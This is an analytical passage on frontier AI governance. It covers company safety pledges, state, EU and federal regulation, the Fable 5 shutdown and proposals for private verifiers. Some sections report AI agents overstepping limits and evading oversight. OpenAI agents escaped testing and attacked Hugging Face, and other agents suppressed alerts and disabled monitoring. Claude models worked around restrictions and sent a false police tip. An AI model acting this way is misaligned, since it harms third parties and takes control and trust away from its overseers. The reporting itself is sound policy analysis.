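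Another of the company's reasons was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. A further reason was that the policy's higher levels called for safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

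*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes another of the company's arguments, that a company has a strong incentive not to admit a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it forces the company to stop work. Any commitment has this weakness if the company that makes it also runs the test.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also set public safety goals, which it described as non-binding. The main change applies to higher levels of danger. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors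 strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break the promise. It changed the policy before reaching the levels it had found unworkable, and the promise had always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the policy's second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

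Few people seem to have read the footnote that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed the company had broken its commitments.

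Competitive pressure is the best explanation for the change. Anthropic itself cites it, and three rivals weakened similar pledges. Vague wording made the retreat easier, since a company that "implicitly" requires something of itself can later dispute how much it required. The evidence for bad faith is weaker, because a cynical company would hardly have published its reasons or added new reports on its own risks. But Anthropic did benefit from being seen to have made a firm promise while the wording left it room to retreat, whether or not anyone there intended this.

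Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit it would not keep its promise to pause than to pretend it would. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They are probably right about honesty, but a pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, which is when Anthropic now says a company should not be expected to pause alone. If Anthropic is right, the remedy is a rule for every developer. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done less to obtain one than its own reasoning called for.

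### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

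The Center's three more specific charges, as summarised in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), were that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. That it dropped the commitments is a matter of record. Saying it did so "quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic publicly announced and explained the new policy. But the announcement, at more than 2,000 words, never uses the word "pause", so a reader could easily have missed what the company had given up.

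The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic but disagree about almost everything else. They include people who campaign for a halt to frontier AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to a company refusing to pause. Their signatures don't show whether Anthropic acted in bad faith or gave in to pressure.

The statement is also not fully independent of the AI Safety Index, so the two should not be counted as separate confirmations. The Future of Life Institute's chair and president both signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the Index's seven reviewers. Ranking Anthropic first is consistent with calling it unsafe, because its grade was only a C+.

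Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, and the company's policy does not appear to have required it. The pause is some evidence against bad faith, since Anthropic could lose customers by delaying releases.

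The pause doesn't replace the old commitment. Anthropic can end the pause at any time. A pause on general release also may not stop a company from using its newest models internally to build better ones, the danger the signatories stressed most.

### What two incidents showed about detection and disclosure

Most safety promises assume that a company will notice when something goes wrong. During the July break-in, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

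California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to provide details of every incident it knows about. No court has tested these claims yet.

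OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. Both sides could be right about disclosure, since a company can be open about a well-known incident and much less open about others.

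The state blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which would combine competitive pressure with bad faith. A simpler possibility is that a company sincerely promises to monitor its agents but is unable to do so. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A more clearly worded promise would not solve that problem, and a fine would help only if it persuaded the company to stop risky tests until its monitoring worked.

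The lawsuit also shows that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. California is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it can use OpenAI's assurances as evidence that the company misled people. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count every misleading statement separately, though, and an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more than the money. Unfortunately, companies may learn to promise less, since it is hard to sue over a goal that a company has labelled non-binding.

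On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

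In one case from July, Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's filters marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Two months is a long time for a company that presents itself as unusually careful, and a more harmful action could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

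These incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the number of incidents each company has published is a poor basis for ranking them, because Anthropic and OpenAI both chose what to search for and how much to reveal. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more failures, so if customers and courts judge it only by the total, it has a reason to stop looking.

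## What statutory regulation requires, and the arguments against it

A statute can take some decisions about testing, disclosure and release away from a company. The lightest statutes only require a company to publish its own rules, while the strictest let an official ban a model.

### From publishing a document to forbidding a model

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Outsiders can then compare what a company does with what it wrote, but the company still writes the framework and can change it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The company with the pathogen finding could probably loosen its framework, launch on time and publish its reasons afterward.

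Public authorities use incident reports to learn what has gone wrong. The reports' value depends mostly on what counts as an incident, and California's definition leaves out a danger that a company discovers in testing before it hurts anyone.

Protecting whistleblowers is a way to learn what a company would rather not report. If staff who work on the gravest risks warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them for it. The act does not protect most other employees, and it does not cover leaks to a newspaper. A tester worried about the pathogen could call the Attorney General, who has no power under the act to stop the launch.

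In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what its framework says. This catches a company that skips its own tests, but a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

A duty to test before release goes further, because the law decides some of the questions the tests must answer. It also binds a careful company's rivals, so they gain nothing by skipping the tests.

The strictest forms of regulation let a regulator decide whether the public gets a model at all. Under a licence, a company cannot release the model until the regulator approves it, as with a new medicine. Under a power to block, the company can release it unless the regulator objects. The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because a licence then keeps safe models from users, while a power to block lets dangerous ones reach them.

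| Duty | Where it is law |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | The EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | The EU and California |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Test the most powerful models | The EU |
| Obey an order to restrict or withdraw a model | The EU |

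### Choosing whom the law binds

A legislature also has to decide what brings a company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare rules triggered by the properties of a model, by the way somebody uses it, and by the size of the company that develops it. They prefer the last. (Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.)

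Regulation usually identifies the models it covers by the computing power used to train them. This worked tolerably well while bigger training runs were the main way to get better models. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a stricter bill called SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power to think about each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

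DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is an even clearer example of a capable model that falls below California's threshold. It performed close to the best American models. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters (numbers the model learns) and 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

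Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and it is unclear whether the computation that produced the text should count. It is also unclear how to treat failed training runs, or a model that keeps learning after release. Different states could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

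If a law applied only to models with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, a developer could avoid it by never testing for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that much of the reason for having a law is to help settle these questions.

Rules about uses have a different problem, which the paper illustrates with HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025. The bill would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that materially affects someone's access to a job, a loan or similar opportunities. Read literally, it might have required both from a medium-sized business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Yet a business that uses a model can do little about a tendency to deceive that the model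 acquired in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law instead covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare frontier developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A rule for companies can also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of a valuable training method, or staff combining a very capable model with a weaker one that knows more about pathogens.

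Under this approach, somebody who spends $50 million adapting a stolen or downloaded model would fall below the threshold, however dangerous the result. A test based on spending could also apply to a company years before one based on revenue would. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed thresholds for both computing power and revenue. This spares small companies, but it also exempts developers whose capable models were trained with less computing power, and well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

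### The laws in force and the laws about to start

The European Union's AI Act imposes the heaviest duties of the four laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to anyone who offers the model in the EU, wherever they are based.

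Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote with advice from industry and others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model around the time of its release, so European officials should learn of a finding about pathogens that Californian officials might not hear about.

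The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months, it is too early to judge how the Commission will use these powers.

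SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Besides the framework and the public reports, a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks it sees in using its models internally. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the embarrassment of a public case may deter it more than the fine.

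Within weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. A state that enforces a company's own rules has to deal with any vagueness in them. The larger case California brought in November, over OpenAI's escaped agents, relies on other laws, so its outcome will be less useful for judging how well SB 53 works.

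New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The signed act is close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

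Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. It is too early to know whether New York and Illinois will enforce their laws.

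In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have blocked such laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set uniform national standards.

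### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market without a statute written for the purpose. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Trump had ordered officials on 2 June to design, by 1 August, a voluntary scheme under which companies could show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

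According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) notes that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check the nationality of so many users.

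Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other companies' public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

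According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. The legal basis was doubtful because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality.

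Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's code or weights. The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability from its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though an engineer can recover the original code from it with enough effort. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

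The order ended before a court could settle the question. In late June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, among other things.

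People who wanted regulation saw a licensing system without the safeguards of a statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but criticised a decision made without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Atlantic Council wanted Congress to pass a law that would also bind later administrations. Anthropic itself repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process.

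People who distrust regulation saw the order as an example of what officials do with such power. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), Frazier, the law scholar who wants regulators to wait for proven risks, treated it as a case of arbitrary power. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* described the order as a significant step towards centralised control of advanced computing.

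The two sides largely agree about what went wrong. The sceptics' argument is weakest where it assumes that the alternative to a statute is no control. Just Security observed that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except private, one-off orders. A new statute would not automatically solve this. Unless Congress also limited the use of export law, a company could meet all the statute's requirements and still receive a letter.

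### What Dario Amodei proposed

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a power to block models, though not this one. Until then the company had mostly supported disclosure laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules, and he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

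His plan would make developers submit any model above a threshold of computing power to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or authorised private organisations could do the tests. The government could stop or reverse a release only if the results were unacceptable, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, contrasted these protections with the Fable letter, which contained no standard.

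By November Amodei wanted the law to cover AI companies' internal work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that an assessment would be required whenever a company began developing a new model or wanted to use one internally. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see whether they could steal a model's weights.

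Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Under the last principle, the government would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Both rules would cover models used only inside a company, which a release licence would not.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps are voluntary, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its CEO wants the law to require.

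Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. He also wanted injured people to keep their right to sue a company that had obeyed the law but been careless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. But five weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had judged a leaked draft of a bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

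The last principle is also the vaguest. Shortly before the essay appeared, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that politicians might rush to adopt a flawed version in a crisis. The 60- to 90-day wait partly answers this complaint, because an inspector could check it. But a law would still have to define a "much stronger" model and say which kinds of research count.

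### What regulators know

Amodei's June essay includes the objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought this was a good reason not to write detailed rules for AI, since they would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

The Fable episode strengthens the objection. If Anthropic's account is right, officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over something that rival products could also do. But lack of expertise in government was not the whole problem. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours in total. Such expertise is of little use if another department can act without drawing on it.

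The objection that officials know too little about AI is almost an argument for the lighter duties, which would help inform them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. An official can require a developer to report a serious accident without knowing how to build a model. Forbidding a model takes much more knowledge, so Amodei would have specialists test it first. His proposal depends on there being enough specialists who do not work for the companies.

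### Rules that fall behind the technology

A computing threshold written into a statute can be out of date within a year or two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations as he does, its requirement that developers publish a risk summary at launch did not apply to those models. Anthropic publishes such documents anyway, but another company might not.

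That is an embarrassing gap for a law less than a year old. SB 53 requires an annual review, but the review cannot close the gap by itself because only the legislature can change the definition. The EU has more room to adjust because the Commission can update its threshold without a new act, and can also designate a model that falls below it if the model is capable enough or has enough users. This leaves companies less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

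Triggers based on a company's size should go out of date more slowly than triggers based on its methods, because companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI change more slowly than their methods do. Duties can also leave out technical detail. A requirement to assess the risk of catastrophe and explain the result would still make sense if developers replaced today's training methods, whereas a list of approved tests might not. But a company could respond with a vague assessment, so somebody has to be able to reject it. Voluntary rules can also go out of date, as Anthropic's trouble with its own biological thresholds showed.

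### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". The term means that a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sacks's reason was that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

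In September, Sacks had made a broader accusation when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that drew attention to AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Whether that is true has no bearing on whether the rules are good. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big companies were creating the regulations in the first place.

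The point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose complying with a law takes 50 staff who each cost $400,000 a year, or $20 million in total. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.04%, a hundredth of that share, for one that takes in $50 billion.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had an effect of this kind. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that, just after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained most. Websites added suppliers again over the following months, but small companies can go out of business in that time.

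The GDPR, however, applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, while the New York and California acts exempt companies below a revenue threshold from the heaviest duties. Those acts therefore put the largest companies at a slight disadvantage to start-ups. The same answer applies to Sacks's complaint about small custom models, as long as the law covers only frontier companies, as Amodei wants. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. That may be a fair worry, but a law that covered small models would make Sacks's complaint much stronger.

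American aviation suggests that a regulator's power to keep competitors out deserves the most suspicion. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In 40 years it did not admit a single new airline to the group that flew the main long-distance routes. Congress abolished its control of routes and fares from 1978, and new airlines appeared, while a separate safety agency went on certifying aircraft. The established airlines had benefited mainly from the board's power to exclude competitors, and much less from safety rules that applied to everyone.

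A duty to publish a framework keeps nobody out of the AI market, but a power to block models could keep newcomers out if officials applied it more strictly to them. A limit on the pace of progress would tend to protect the leading company. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against California and New York's laws, and more serious against the last of Amodei's principles. Using the same published tests for every company and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce the danger but not remove it.

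### What compliance costs, and what it delays

There are few good figures for what compliance costs frontier developers, partly because most of the duties are so new. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that for an average high-risk AI system that cost about €170,000 to supply, complying with the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these add 5% to 9% to the cost. But this was a forecast for ordinary products, such as software for sorting job applicants, and is a poor guide to compliance costs for a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

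Rules about uses probably cost the most, because they apply to many more organisations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. It left the duties for the largest models in place. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that people discover much of the value of a new technology by trying it in unexpected ways, and that a business may not experiment if it must write an impact assessment first.

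The delay regulation causes can do more harm than the paperwork. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but users in the European Union did not get it until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. If an AI system could help doctors save 1,200 lives a year, a four-month delay would mean 400 deaths that it could have helped prevent. Supporters of regulation should count those deaths as well as the lives a safety rule might save.

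By this measure the American state laws impose little burden. None of their main duties makes a company wait for permission, and a large developer already writes most of the documents for its own purposes. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, a longer interruption than anything SB 53 requires. Testing before release is a greater burden, but companies can do much of it while preparing the product. Licensing could cause long delays if the regulator had too few staff, so a legislature that wants it should fund enough staff first.

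### Handing the lead to a rival

The last objection is that a country that regulates alone will fall behind one that does not. For the United States the rival is China, and the American lead can be measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, as Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

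These numbers understate the real lead if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. They may also be too large or too small for a particular danger, since benchmarks do not measure how well a model helps a hacker or a biologist. Three months is a reasonable figure for testing the objection because it is the least favourable to regulation.

A duty to publish or report barely shortens that lead. A month of tests before release would cut the lead in publicly released models from three months to two. The delay would not grow with each release, because the company would keep developing the next model during the tests.

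A speed limit is different, because the delay accumulates. Suppose a new model would make a company's research *k* times as fast as the old one does, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. Research continues at the old speed in the meantime. The time lost is

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

for each generation of models. For the waits that Anthropic has adopted or proposed, this gives:

| Wait | New model makes research 25% faster | New model doubles its speed |
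|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait would use up a three-month lead after seven or eight generations. If the model doubles the speed of research, the lead would be gone after three generations, or after two with a 90-day wait. The objection is therefore weak against nearly every rule now in force. It is strongest against a speed limit when AI is accelerating AI research most, which is also when the limit would be most useful.

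The calculation assumes that Chinese developers will keep the same pace even if American ones slow down. That is too pessimistic if companies that copy the leader slow down when it does. Amodei also argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants tighter export controls on chips for this reason. But Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, a long American slowdown would need China's agreement.

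China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The rules are largely about political content, so they do little to prevent a pandemic, but complying with them takes time. Anthropic postponed training by six weeks, which is half of the three-month lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, yet his company accepted it even though no law required it and no competitor had promised to do the same.

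## Private checks under public authority

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body or private firms check frontier developers, and a public authority can overrule or replace the checkers. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, was backed by a regulator but had no legal powers of its own. The proposals for AI would add those powers. Some would have developers govern one another through a single compulsory body, and others would have independent verifiers compete to inspect developers.

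### An industry body with legal force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, who must join it to trade securities. It writes rules on matters such as honest dealing and record-keeping, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees the rules. A member can appeal against a punishment to FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

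Thomas proposes this as a model for AI, partly because rules can be changed quickly. Minor changes take effect at once, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while major ones need approval first, which often takes a few months. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. American courts have generally not let anyone sue FINRA for damages over its regulatory work, though customers can still bring claims against their brokers.

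In Thomas's compulsory version of the Frontier Model Forum, each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a new public agency. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. A model that scored above a set threshold on a biological test would have to pass further tests before release. If the company released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

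This would have the people who know the models best work on the rules, and it would bind every American rival at once. But members of an industry also share interests. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the dealers, had failed to stop them. In response, the SEC required it to put more public representatives on its board.

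A dozen AI developers could agree on a lenient rule more easily than 3,000 brokers could. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, but he thinks it would also be easier to supervise. That is true only if the agency has experts who can tell when a proposed test is too easy, and one of the main reasons for this design is that government has too few such experts.

Borrowed staff are a further worry because they will return to their employers. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

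### Verifiers who compete

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set a goal and license private regulators, which would each devise their own way of achieving it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Regulators would compete for clients by offering better or cheaper methods, and would lose their licences if their clients kept missing the government's goal.

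Hadfield argued for licensed verifiers again in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She compared their work to an independent crash test, whereas an audit only checks whether a lab has kept its word. She did not want the government to run the tests itself, because good enough tests do not exist yet. She argued that steady demand for verification would attract the money and talent to invent them.

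Thomas objects that the government could not know whether the verifiers' results were valid without running its own tests, which would duplicate the verifiers' work. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk, because officials cannot count catastrophes that have not happened the way they could count deaths from self-driving cars, so they have to judge the verifiers' methods.

The market would also be tiny. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a similar proposal from OpenAI, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five and suggests that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent. A verifier with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one of them left.

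### The two federal texts of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft gave a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that CAISI would have received $100 million a year and become a regulator, licensing "independent verification organizations" and writing rules for them.

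It was less clear what would happen if a verifier found a model too dangerous. Hadfield wrote that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the model's release. Bullock thought a company that hired a verifier and opened its records might not have to act on the verifier's advice. They could both be right, since an attorney general's power to go to court doesn't by itself require the company to fix the problem.

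On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would transfer licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. Another of Obernolte's bills, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

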